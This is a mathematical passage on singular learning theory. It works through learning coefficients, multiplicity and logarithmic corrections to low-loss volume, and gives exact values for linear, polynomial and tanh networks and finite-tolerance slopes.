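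Amir and Ghosh consider a probability distribution over parameters with density proportional to e^(−nK), where K is a sum of even powers of single parameters. If the highest power is 2k_max, the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks as n^(−1/k_max). This average therefore shrinks as n^(−1/2) for both w₁² + w₂⁴ and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. But the Laplace integral, which is the total weight before normalization, shrinks as n^(−3/4) for the first and n^(−1/2) for the second.

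The loss can also grow most slowly along a curve rather than a straight line. For example, (w₁ − w₂²)² + w₂⁸ grows as the second or fourth power of the distance from the origin along every straight line through it, but only as the eighth power along the parabola w₁ = w₂², so α = 8.

We recover λ from paths by counting them. We write a path as a power series in t, w(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + …, where each coefficient is a vector of d numbers. Requiring K(w(t)) to start at order n imposes some number of independent conditions on the coefficients. For polynomial losses, a theorem of Jaudon implies that λ is the smallest value, over all n, of the number of conditions divided by n. Grulha describes a similar relation for complex functions.

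For w₁² + w₂⁴, the best choice is n = 4. The first parameter must start at order t², which removes two coefficients, and the second at order t, which removes one, so the ratio is ¾. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, both parameters need only start at order t, which gives two conditions and a ratio of 2/4 = ½. For the curved loss, n = 8 requires w₂ to start at order t and w₁ − w₂² at order t⁴, which gives five conditions and a ratio of ⅝.

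### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

A common numerical remedy for a zero determinant is to add a small constant δ to every eigenvalue. The determinant becomes

det(H + δI) = δ^(d−r) × ∏(μ_i + δ), taken over the positive eigenvalues,

where I is the identity matrix. It is now positive, so the ellipsoid formula gives a finite volume. But this is the volume for a different loss, K + ½δ|w − w\*|², approximated by its quadratic part. If training really includes such a penalty, as in Smith and Le's regression, the new loss may be the right one to study. As an approximation to the original loss, the formula has two faults. For fixed δ its exponent is always d/2, and it gives the same volume for all losses with the same Hessian.

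The table shows both faults for the three losses whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0, with δ = 0.01 and both weights between −1 and 1.

| | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² | 0.040 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| (w₁ − w₂²)² + w₂⁸ | 0.012 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 0.0035 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Formula with δ = 0.01, for all three | 0.0044 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula happens to be close for w₁² + w₂⁴, but at ε = 10⁻⁸ it is too small by a factor of about 8 for that loss and about 900 for w₁².

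Letting δ shrink along with ε changes the exponent by an amount that depends on how fast δ shrinks. If δ is proportional to ε, each flat direction is treated as having a fixed width, and the formula's volume scales as ε^(r/2), whose exponent is the lower bound on λ. If δ is proportional to √ε, each flat direction is treated as quartic, and the volume scales as ε^((d+r)/4), whose exponent is the upper bound. We would need to know g to choose the correct rate.

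The same constant appears in MacKay's effective dimension, an older count of the parameters that matter,

γ(δ) = Σ μ_i/(μ_i + δ).

The quantity γ equals d minus the slope of log det(H + δI) against log δ. Each eigenvalue of H much larger than δ adds almost one to γ, and each one much smaller adds almost zero. With eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0, for example, γ is 1.49 at δ = 0.01 and 1.99 at δ = 10⁻⁴. As δ goes to zero, γ rises towards the rank r, which is 2 here, but never exceeds it. Since r ≤ 2λ, γ never exceeds 2λ either, and it is less than 2λ whenever the remainder g is not identically zero.

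## Multiplicity and the logarithmic correction

Almost every loss so far has had multiplicity m = 1, so its low-loss volume follows a plain power law. The two-weight model with a true slope of 0 is an exception. Its excess loss is ½w₁²w₂², its minimum set is a pair of crossing axes, and its volume contains a logarithm. The logarithm does not change λ, but it makes the volume several times larger at ordinary tolerances and makes the exponent hard to estimate from the volume until ε is extremely small.

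### The area around two crossing axes

Drop the factor ½ and let K = w₁²w₂² on the square where both weights lie between 0 and 1. With δ = √ε, the condition K < ε means w₁w₂ < δ. When w₁ is below δ, every w₂ qualifies, which gives an area of δ. For larger w₁, the permitted values of w₂ run from 0 to δ/w₁, and integrating this length from w₁ = δ to 1 gives δ log(1/δ). The total is

V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

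so λ = ½, m = 2 and C = ½. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the area is 0.056. The bare power √ε, which is the exact area for the loss w₁² on the same square, gives only 0.010.

Furman and Lau write the number of bits needed to single out the near-minimal set as −λ log₂ ε plus a term of order log log(1/ε), which disappears when m = 1. For the crossing axes at ε = 10⁻⁴, the main term is 6.6 bits and the logarithm lowers the total by 2.5 bits.

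### Longer products

A chain of d weights, f(x) = w₁w₂⋯w_d x with a true slope of 0, has an excess loss proportional to w₁²w₂²⋯w_d². On the unit cube, again without the constant factor,

V(ε) = δ Σ (log 1/δ)^j / j!, summed from j = 0 to d − 1.

The leading term is √ε (log 1/ε)^(d−1) / (2^(d−1)(d−1)!). Hence m = d, while λ stays at ½ however long the chain is.

*Divisorial Persistent Homology and Volume Asymptotics of Complex Pairs* (Grulha, 2026) explains the logarithms using logarithmic coordinates, which can also be used to derive the sum. The coordinates are t_j = −log w_j, and each runs from 0 to infinity. In these coordinates, the original volume has density e^(−s), where s = t₁ + … + t_d, and the condition K < ε becomes s > log(1/δ). The density depends only on s, and the region between s and s + ds has volume s^(d−1)/(d−1)! ds in the t coordinates. Integrating e^(−s) s^(d−1)/(d−1)!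 from log(1/δ) to infinity therefore gives the formula. Each extra weight adds one more power of the logarithm because it adds another coordinate over which the same total s can be divided.

The sum is the first d terms of the series for e^(log 1/δ) = 1/δ. When d is well above log(1/δ), these terms add up to nearly 1/δ, so V is close to 1. With ten weights, the near-minimal set fills 98% of the cube at ε = 10⁻⁴. With a hundred weights, it still fills about half the cube at ε = 10⁻⁸⁷.

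### Ties between coordinates

The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that tie for the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). In the product of d squares, every coordinate has the ratio ½, so all d tie.

The earlier formula for two coordinates with unequal ratios a₁ and a₂ shows how a tie produces a logarithm. It contains the quotient (ε^(a₁)/a₁ − ε^(a₂)/a₂)/(a₂ − a₁). As a₂ approaches a₁, this quotient becomes minus the derivative of ε^a/a with respect to a, and differentiating ε^a produces a factor of log ε. In practice, a near-tie looks much like an exact tie. The ratios for w₁²⁰w₂²² are 1/20 and 1/22, so m = 1, but ε^(1/20) and ε^(1/22) differ by less than a factor of e until ε is below 10⁻⁹⁵.

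Tied coordinates count together toward m only if they vanish at the same point. The loss w₁²(1 − w₁)² is zero on two opposite edges of the unit square, and both edges have the ratio ½. The edges never meet, so the low-loss strips along them have a total area of about 2√ε, and m = 1. Equal powers in a sum also do not count as a tie. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, one blow-up gives a single coordinate with the smallest ratio, ¾, so m = 1. Grulha uses the complex version of this loss to warn against reading m from a count of points on the Newton diagram.

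For losses in separate parameters, Lin gives rules for combining multiplicities:

- In a product K₁K₂ with equal exponents, the multiplicities add. With unequal exponents, the factor with the smaller exponent supplies both λ and m.
- In a sum K₁ + K₂, the exponents add and the multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1.

Adding w₃² to w₁²w₂² therefore raises λ to 1 and leaves m at 2. If we instead add a second crossing, w₃²w₄², λ is again 1 but m rises to 3.

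Whether ratios tie also depends on the network's shape. In Muta and Imaizumi's network with ten outputs, the term |a|²|b|² has the unequal ratios 9/2 and 1, so m = 1. If the network had three outputs instead, a would have two coordinates, as b does, so both ratios would be 1 and m would be 2.

### The order of the pole

The zeta function for w₁²w₂² on the unit square is the product of two identical integrals,

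ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)²,

which has a double pole at −½, in line with m = 2. With d squares the power is d.

We can recover the double pole from the volume. Differentiating V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)) gives ¼t^(−1/2) log(1/t), so

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ t^z · ¼t^(−1/2) log(1/t) dt = ¼/(z + ½)².

Without the logarithm, the integral of t^(z−1/2) would be 1/(z + ½), which has a simple pole. Each power of log(1/t) raises the order of the pole by one. Lin notes that m never exceeds the number of parameters d, and the product of d squares has m = d.

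Multiplicity, like λ, depends on whether we work over the real or complex numbers. Over the complex numbers, x² + y² factors into two linear terms, so its zero set is two crossing lines, and Grulha gives it multiplicity 2. Over the real numbers, the region where w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε has area πε, with no logarithmic factor, so the multiplicity is 1.

### A curvature integral that diverges

The integral of one over the square root of the reduced determinant gave the volume around a smooth minimum set, but it is infinite for the crossing axes. Across the axis at the point (a, 0), the loss is a²w₂², so the curvature is 2a². The low-loss strip above the axis has width √ε/a there, and the integral of 1/a from 0 to 1 diverges.

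The actual area is finite because the strips along the two axes merge near the origin. They meet where the width √ε/a equals a, which is at a = ε^(1/4). Integrating √ε/a from there to 1 gives ¼√ε log(1/ε) for each axis. The square with side ε^(1/4) at the corner lies inside the near-minimal set and adds √ε. The exact total area is therefore √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

Along each axis, every stretch from a to 2a contributes the same area, √ε log 2, down to a cutoff at distance ε^(1/4) from the origin. Each time ε falls by a factor of 10⁴, the cutoff moves ten times closer to the origin, which adds another factor of ten in distance on both axes. The number of stretches therefore grows like log(1/ε), which gives the area its logarithmic factor.

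A logarithm appears only when the curvature falls at this rate. For w₁²w₂⁴, the curvature at height b on the vertical axis is 2b⁴, so the integrand is proportional to 1/b². Its integral diverges as a power of the cutoff, which changes the exponent from ½ to ¼ and leaves no logarithm. Similarly, the loss w₁²w₂²(w₁ − w₂)² is zero on three lines through the origin, and its curvature at distance a along each line is proportional to a⁴. Its volume shrinks as ε^(1/3) with m = 1.

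Nor do the branches of W₀ have to cross. The loss

K = w₁²w₂² + w₁⁶ + w₂⁶

is zero only at the origin, yet it has λ = ½ and m = 2. The sixth powers limit the strips to a distance of about ε^(1/6), but the stretch between ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/6) still grows longer on a logarithmic scale as ε shrinks. On the unit square the leading term is (1/6)√ε log(1/ε), a third of its size without the sixth powers.

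Lin gives a way to find λ and m for losses that meet a non-degeneracy condition. The powers in each term give a point, here (2, 2), (6, 0) and (0, 6). These points and everything above and to the right of them have a convex hull, which the diagonal line through the points (t, t) enters at t = 1/λ. In two dimensions, m is 1 if the line enters through the interior of an edge and 2 if it enters at a corner. For this loss it enters at the corner (2, 2), so λ = ½ and m = 2. For w₁² + w₂⁴ it enters through the edge between (2, 0) and (0, 4) at t = 4/3, so λ = ¾ and m = 1.

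### How slowly the exponent appears

The slope of log V against log ε at a given tolerance is the finite-tolerance exponent λ(ε). For the crossing axes,

λ(ε) = ½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)).

The table gives this slope for products of different lengths. The limit is 0.50 in every row.

| Number of squares d | Volume at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Slope at 10⁻⁴ | Slope at 10⁻⁸ | Slope at 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
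| 2 | 0.056 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

For the loss w₁²w₂², the slope comes within 0.01 of its limit only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A correction that is a power of ε, like the one for w₁²w₂⁴, becomes negligible at much larger ε. Comparing the volumes at ε and ε/2 cancels the constant C but not the logarithm.

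A fit that assumes m = 1 puts a straight line through points that lie on a slight curve. The line through the areas at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ has a slope of 0.435 and a constant of about 3.1. It misses the true area at 10⁻⁶ by less than 5%, so noisy measurements would probably not reveal the error. At 10⁻¹⁶, the extrapolated line gives 1.7 times the true area.

For small ε, the slope is approximately

λ − (m − 1)/log(1/ε).

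A fit that ignores the logarithm therefore tends to underestimate λ. If we know m, we can add the missing term. For the crossing axes, this changes the estimates from 0.41 to 0.52 at 10⁻⁴ and from 0.451 to 0.505 at 10⁻⁸. But we usually do not know m, and other features of a loss can also make the slope drift.

The same problem arises when we sample parameters instead of measuring volumes. If we draw w with density proportional to e^(−nK), the average of nK(w) tends to λ as n grows, but falls short of it by about (m − 1)/log n. For the crossing axes, where λ = 1/2, the average is 0.437 at n = 10⁶. The shortfalls from independent parts of a model add up. A sum of 100 separate crossings has λ = 50 and m = 101, and the average at n = 10⁶ is about 43.7.

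Estimates from real data also have random error. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, studies an estimator of λ based on the variance of the log-likelihood. The estimator's random error shrinks only as 1/√(log n). Averaging over many simulated data sets reduces this error, but reducing the bias requires larger data sets.

The multiplicity also affects the choice between models, because the log evidence contains the term (m − 1) log log n. With λ = ½, m = 2 and n = 10⁶, the penalty λ log n is 6.9 nats, and this term reduces it by 2.6. The singular Bayesian information criterion of Drton and Plummer includes both terms. When λ and m are unknown, they propose using an upper bound for λ and setting m to 1, both of which increase the penalty. Imai replaces the bound with an estimate of λ but also omits the log log n term. Watanabe's widely applicable criterion, WBIC, does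 not require λ or m, and its expected value can differ from the expected log evidence by a term of order log log n.

### Equal exponents, unequal volumes

If two minima have the same λ, the one with the larger m has more low-loss volume around it once ε is small enough. The ratio of its volume to the other's is a constant times a positive power of log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Lin therefore ranks pairs (λ, m) first by λ and then, when λ is equal, puts the pair with the larger m lower.

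On the crossing axes, the local learning coefficient is ½ at every minimum, including the origin. Only the multiplicity differs, with m = 2 at the origin and m = 1 elsewhere. As ε shrinks, the low-loss area gradually concentrates around the origin. The part of the unit square where both weights are below 0.1 contains 18% of that area at ε = 10⁻⁴, 55% at 10⁻⁸ and 69% at 10⁻¹². This share tends to one, as does the share in any smaller square at the origin.

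Constant factors can delay the advantage of a larger m. A region with m = 1 and volume 10√ε has more low-loss volume than the crossing axes until ε falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

As ε → 0, a difference in λ outweighs any difference in m, because every positive power of 1/ε eventually exceeds every power of log(1/ε). But if the difference in λ is small, this may happen only at very small ε. For example, a volume of exactly ε^0.45 has the smaller exponent, but it exceeds √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) only when ε is below about 4 × 10⁻³².

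## Exact exponents for models whose singularities have been worked out

Resolving singularities gives λ for any analytic loss, but usually one model at a time. For a few families, mathematicians have found λ for every model size, and it is often far below d/2. Even when the architecture stays the same, λ also depends on the true function.

### A chain of single weights

The simplest family is the chain f(x) = w₁w₂⋯w_L x, which has d = L parameters. If the true slope is zero, then λ = ½ and m = L, as we saw for products of squares. If the true slope is c ≠ 0, the excess loss is ½(w₁⋯w_L − c)². On the minimum set, the derivative of the product with respect to w_i is c/w_i, which is never zero, so we can use u = w₁⋯w_L − c as one of the coordinates. The loss becomes ½u², so λ = ½ and m = 1.

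The classical value d/2 would be L/2, which is 50 for 100 weights. But λ is still ½, because the weights together determine only one number, the slope.

### Two linear layers

A two-layer linear network replaces the single weights with matrices. It predicts ABx, where B is an h×N matrix and A is an M×h matrix, so there are N inputs, h hidden units and M outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression because the rank of AB cannot exceed h. Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ in 2005 for all sizes and for every rank R of the true matrix. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, states the result in four cases.

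| Condition | λ |
|---|---|
| N + R > M + h | [hM + R(N − h)]/2 |
| M + R > N + h | [hN + R(M − h)]/2 |
| h + R > M + N | MN/2 |
| none of these | [2(h + R)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (h + R)²]/8, plus ⅛ if N + M + h + R is odd |

Muta and Imaizumi's network (N = 3, h = 2, M = 10 and R = 1) satisfies the second condition. The formula gives λ = 7, the smallest of the three local coefficients they found.

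A larger network with N = M = h = 10 has 200 weights, so d/2 = 100. The last row gives λ = 37.5 if the true matrix is zero, 47 if it has rank 5, and 50 if it has rank 10.

We can recover the first and last of these values by counting conditions. If the true matrix is invertible, A and B must be invertible too, and AB = C imposes 100 independent conditions, one for each entry of the true matrix C. Half of 100 is 50. If the true matrix is zero, the count depends on the rank k of A. Matrices of rank k have codimension (10 − k)². Each of the ten columns of B must then lie in the kernel of A, which imposes k conditions per column. The total is

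(10 − k)² + 10k.

The codimension is 100 when k is 0 or 10, but only 75 when k = 5. The largest piece of the minimum set therefore has codimension 75, and half of that is 37.5.

### Deeper linear networks

In 2024 Aoyagi extended the formula to linear networks with any number of layers and any widths. The general expression is long, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) that λ always equals its upper bound q/2, where q is the codimension of the minimum set. They therefore call deep linear networks "mildly singular".

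The table gives λ for networks with ten units in every layer, including the inputs and outputs.

| Layers of weights L | d/2 | λ, true rank 0 | λ, true rank 5 | λ, true rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* concludes that λ decreases as layers are added, and offers this as one reason deep linear networks are effective. The table only partly supports this. Depth has no effect on λ when the true matrix has full rank. With a lower rank R, λ stops falling once there are 10 − R layers.

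The multiplicity, however, can keep growing. For a true matrix of zero and L layers of width h, with L at least h, Aoyagi's formula reduces to m = h(L − h) + 1. For h = 1 this is L, as in the scalar chain. (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's version of the formula omits the final 1, and would give L − 1.) With width 10 and 100 layers, m is 901. The leading correction to the slope of log V, (m − 1)/log(1/ε), is still a tenth of λ = 27.5 at ε = 10⁻¹⁴². The exponent is exact, but it describes the volume accurately only at tolerances too small for practical use.

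When the true matrix is zero, the order of the widths does not affect λ either. A network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has 10 weights and one with widths 2, 3 and 2 has 12, but both have λ = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this surprising, since reordering the layers can completely change the pieces that make up the minimum set. Their proof uses topology, but they expect an elementary proof exists.

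Giving every unit a bias adds only M/2 to λ, where M is the number of outputs, because the hidden biases shift the output by a constant, which the output biases can already do.

Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic models with known coefficients, and used them to test sampling estimates.

### An algorithm for two parameters

When a model has only two parameters, we can find λ without a formula for the whole family. Reading λ directly from the Newton polygon requires a non-degeneracy condition. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (August 2026) presents an algorithm that works for any polynomial with rational coefficients, even when that condition fails.

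Its test case is a network that multiplies two inputs by a 2×2 matrix. The matrix has θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂² on its diagonal and θ₁² in the other two places. The true function is zero, and the minimum of interest is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The excess loss and the sum of the squared matrix entries are each at most a constant times the other, so they have the same λ. We can therefore study

(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴.

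The diagonal enters the Newton polygon of this polynomial at t = 1, which suggests λ = 1. But the quadratic part is zero along the line θ₁ = −θ₂, where the loss grows only as a fourth power. The polygon does not reflect this because the line is not one of the coordinate axes. Setting w₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ and w₂ = θ₂ turns the line into an axis, and the loss becomes

w₁² + 2(w₁ − w₂)⁴ + w₂⁴.

Close to the origin, this lies between w₁² + w₂⁴ and 17(w₁² + w₂⁴). So λ = ¾, the value we found earlier with two blow-ups.

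Varchenko's general method repeats this kind of substitution. Each edge of the polygon corresponds to part of the polynomial. If that part contains a factor y − bx^p raised to a power higher than t, the loss is unusually low along the curve y = bx^p. We then substitute y + bx^p for y, which straightens the curve, and draw the polygon again. When no such factor remains, λ = 1/t.

This procedure may never end. Consider the loss (y − x − xy)², which is zero along the curve

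y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + ….

Each substitution removes one term of this infinite series. The successive polygons give estimates of 1, ¾, ⅔, ⅝ and so on, which approach the true coefficient, ½, without reaching it.

The 2026 algorithm stops after a number of steps that depends on the polynomial's degrees D_x and D_y in the two variables. The paper proves that the algorithm never needs substitutions of degree (D_y + ½)D_x or higher. If a factor with too high a power remains at that point, λ is one divided by the power. In the example, the bound is 5 and the power is 2, so the algorithm returns ½.

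### Polynomial networks of increasing depth

The same paper makes the network deeper by applying the matrix L times and raising each hidden value to the power a between applications. The network still has only two parameters, so d/2 = 1 at every depth.

| Activation degree a | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | – |
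| 4 | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | – | – |

The three missing computations did not finish within an hour. At a = 2 and L = 5, halving the tolerance reduces the low-loss area by less than 2%.

All twelve values fit

λ = 3(a − 1) / (4(a^L − 1)),

and a rescaling argument explains why. The output is a polynomial of degree S = 1 + a + … + a^(L−1) in the matrix entries, because each new layer raises the previous output to the power a and multiplies it by one more entry. Set w₁ = t²s₁ and w₂ = ts₂. For small t, every matrix entry is then close to t² times a function of s₁ and s₂, so the loss scales as t^(4S) and the area as t³. The leading part of the loss is zero only at the origin, because the rescaled matrix gives a non-zero output unless s₁ = s₂ = 0. Hence λ = 3/(4S), which is the formula above, and it holds for every depth and every activation degree of at least 2.

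The steep fall depends on the true function being zero and on every layer using the same matrix. If all the matrix's entries are small, the product of many copies is extremely small, so a large region of parameter space gives functions almost indistinguishable from zero.

### Hidden units that the true function does not need

The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ also arises in ordinary statistics. In *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, Kurumadani (2024) considers an equal mixture of two binomial distributions, each with two trials, whose success probabilities are ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and ½ + θ₂. The true distribution is a single binomial with probability ½. Changing θ₁ shifts the average probability. Changing θ₂ alone moves the two probabilities apart, which affects the predictions only to second order. The leading terms of the excess loss are θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, so λ is again ¾.

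Kurumadani's general result says that if r parameters act at first order and the other d − r only from order k, then

λ = ½(r + (d − r)/k).

The result requires these effects to be linearly independent. A parameter that acts at order k then counts as 1/k of a parameter.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, applies similar counting to networks with one hidden layer. Suppose that the network has s more hidden units than the true function needs, and consider the minimum where all the weights of these spare units are zero. The units that the true function needs contribute all their weights to 2λ. Kurumadani describes the contribution of the spare units as a shopping problem:

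- The items are terms in the Taylor series of the spare units' output, and a term of order j costs j.
- The budget is the number of weights into the spare units.
- The number of weights out of the spare units limits how many items we can buy.

We allocate the spare units first to the items that require the fewest, and may cover only a fraction of the last one. The number of items covered, including any fraction, is an upper bound on what the spare units add to 2λ.

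For tanh units with one input and one output, the available orders are 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one item of each. The orders of the first k items sum to k², so s spare units add √s to 2λ when s is a perfect square. For example, 100 spare units have 200 weights, so they add 100 to d/2 but only 5 to λ. In this case the bound equals the exact local coefficient, which Aoyagi had already derived.

The network also has minima that compute the same function but where the spare units copy the incoming weights of a unit that the true function uses. With one input and one output, these minima have a smaller coefficient than the minimum with all spare weights at zero when there are few spare units. The coefficients are equal at nine spare units, and with ten or more, the minimum with all spare weights at zero has the smaller coefficient.

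With several inputs, the bound may be too high. For the linear network with N = M = h = 10 and a true matrix of zero, it gives 50 instead of 37.5. The proof covers only the loss near typical values of the incoming weights B. A typical B is invertible, so AB = 0 only when A = 0, which requires 100 conditions. The rank-5 matrices that need only 75 conditions are outside that region.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* divides the hidden units into groups and adds up the groups' coefficients, each computed with the formula for two-layer linear networks and one extra input to represent the bias. It leaves out units that output zero for every input at all parameters near the minimum. For example, the model v·ReLU(wx + b) has three parameters. If the true function is ReLU(x) and the inputs include both signs, the linear formula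 with N = 2 and M = h = R = 1 gives λ = 1, which is half the number of quantities that determine the function (its slope and the position of its corner). The theorem gives no procedure for forming the groups in a given network, so it is harder to apply than the linear formula.

### When the space of functions is singular

The set of functions that a network can compute may have singular points, where the set crosses itself or narrows to a cusp. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves that crossings alone do not lower λ for networks whose activation functions are powers, although we might expect λ to be smaller when the true function is at a singular point.

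Let d′ be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group. If the network's output changes to first order in d′ independent directions at every parameter that computes the true function, then λ = d′/2 and m = 1, the same values as for nearly every other true function. In one example, the true function is at a singular point, with d′ = 8 and λ = 4. If the number of independent directions falls to r at some parameter in the interior of the region, then λ ≤ (d′ + r)/4, which is below d′/2.

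Suppose a model with one parameter t predicts the pair (t² − 1, t³ − t), with Gaussian noise of variance one. As t varies, the pair traces a curve that passes through (0, 0) twice, at t = 1 and t = −1. If (0, 0) is the truth, the excess loss is close to 4(t − 1)² near t = 1 and 4(t + 1)² near t = −1, so λ = ½, the same as everywhere else on the curve. The crossing does not change λ because the two values of t are far apart in parameter space, where we measure volume. If the model instead predicts (t², t³), the curve has a cusp at t = 0. When the truth is (0, 0), the excess loss is ½(t⁴ + t⁶), so λ = ¼.

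Graziani's theorem also applies to a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs that cubes each hidden value. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c³ leaves the network's output unchanged, so there are ten dimensions of symmetry and d′ = 190. For nearly every true function that the network can compute, λ is therefore 95, close to d/2 = 100. The linear network of the same size also has 200 weights, but its λ never exceeds 50.

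If the true function is zero, however, Kurumadani's bound for the cubic network is 100/6, or about 16.7. The excess loss is then at most a constant times the sixth power of the size of the incoming weights, so the near-minimal set contains every parameter whose 100 incoming weights are all smaller in size than some multiple of ε^(1/6). These parameters occupy a volume proportional to ε^(100/6). The same architecture can have a coefficient of 95 for one true function and less than 17 for another.

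### Architectures without exact values

Exact values also exist for restricted Boltzmann machines, some mixture models and Bayesian networks, and factor analysis. But nobody has a formula for most networks in practical use. Kurumadani notes that general formulas remain largely unknown even for networks with a single hidden layer and analytic activations. The ReLU result covers only networks with one hidden layer, and none of the results above applies to convolutional networks or transformers.

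For transformers, researchers have only sampling estimates of the learning coefficient, including estimates for individual attention heads. If we froze all but two of the weights, the two-parameter algorithm could give some exact values for comparison, as long as the resulting loss is comparable to a polynomial.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* reports that, for models with more than two parameters, no known general algorithm computes the learning coefficient λ without resolution of singularities. Programs can find complex thresholds from the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, but no known method identifies which of its roots is −λ.

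## How the volume behaves at tolerances that are not tiny

Even an exact value of λ describes only how the volume shrinks in the limit as ε goes to zero. Compressing a network, comparing two minima and fitting a model to finite data all involve a positive tolerance, where the volume may shrink at quite a different rate.

### The slope at one tolerance

We have already met the finite-tolerance exponent for products of squares. For any volume it is

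λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε = εV′(ε)/V(ε).

Bushnaq and colleagues define λ(ε) by leaving the limit out of the definition of λ. They want to count the parameters that affect what a network computes, and they regard a network after finite training as an algorithm plus noise. In the limit, only exact degeneracies lower λ, so a direction that changes the loss by less than the noise still counts in full. They propose 2λ(ε) as the effective parameter count, with the loss replaced by the mean squared change in the network's outputs.

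Their example has one parameter and the loss K = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If the near-minimal interval ends at ±w, the slope is

λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

The slope is close to ¼ when w is much larger than c and close to ½ when w is much smaller. At w = c, the slope is ⅓ and the tolerance is 2c⁴. With c = 0.1, the quadratic term dominates only when ε is well below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues put the change in slope at a tolerance of about c^(1/4), which is far too high.

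The slopes at all tolerances together determine the volume. If ε_max is the largest excess loss in the region W, then V(ε_max) is the volume of W, and integrating the slope gives

log(Vol(W)/V(ε)) = ∫ λ(t) dt/t, taken from ε to ε_max.

The left side is the number of nats needed to single out the near-minimal set. It equals the area under the curve of λ(t) against log t, and λ is only the height this curve approaches as t goes to zero.

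### A non-singular model that looks singular

We have seen a square cut off the ends of a long, narrow ellipse as one curvature fell at a fixed tolerance. Now fix the curvatures and vary ε instead. Let K = w₁² + δw₂² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶. The Hessian has full rank, so λ = 1. The area is πε/√δ for ε up to δ, and for ε between δ and 1 it is

V(ε) = 2√(ε − δ) + (2ε/√δ) arcsin √(δ/ε).

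Once ε is well above δ, this is close to 4√ε, which is the exact area for the singular loss w₁².

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂² | Area for w₁² | λ(ε) for w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0399 | 0.0400 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0124 | 0.0126 | 0.52 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0051 | 0.0057 | 0.61 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0031 | 0.0040 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000031 | 0.00040 | 1 |

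At ε = 10⁻⁴ the two areas differ by less than 0.2%, so anyone measuring the exponent there would almost certainly conclude that the model is singular with exponent ½. The exact exponent, in turn, does not describe the long range of tolerances over which w₂ hardly matters. Singling out the near-minimal set at ε = 10⁻⁸ takes 11.8 nats, but it would take 18.4 if the slope were 1 all the way down from ε = 1.

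For a fixed ε, the volume changes continuously as δ goes to zero, but λ jumps from 1 to ½ when δ reaches zero. A change in the loss that is too small to notice can therefore change the exponent. In a model with many parameters, the jump can be much larger, because adding an arbitrarily weak quadratic penalty centred on the minimum raises λ there to d/2.

The slope may also never settle within the range of tolerances used in practice. Suppose K is a sum of terms δ_i w_i² with δ_i = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Each time ε falls by a factor of ten, roughly one more direction begins to limit the volume. This adds about ½ to the slope, so the volume does not follow a power law over that range.

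Near-flat directions make λ(ε) rise as ε shrinks, and so do the logarithms that come with a multiplicity above 1. Several basins in one region have the opposite effect. If their volumes V_i add up to V, differentiating the sum gives

λ(ε) = Σ (V_i/V) λ_i(ε),

an average of the basins' slopes weighted by their shares of the volume. As ε shrinks, the basin with the smallest exponent takes a growing share, and the average falls towards that exponent.

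### When the smaller exponent starts to win

Let basins A and B have volumes C_A ε^(λ_A) and C_B ε^(λ_B), with λ_B smaller than λ_A. Setting the volumes equal gives the crossover below which B is larger,

ε\* = (C_B/C_A)^(1/(λ_A − λ_B)).

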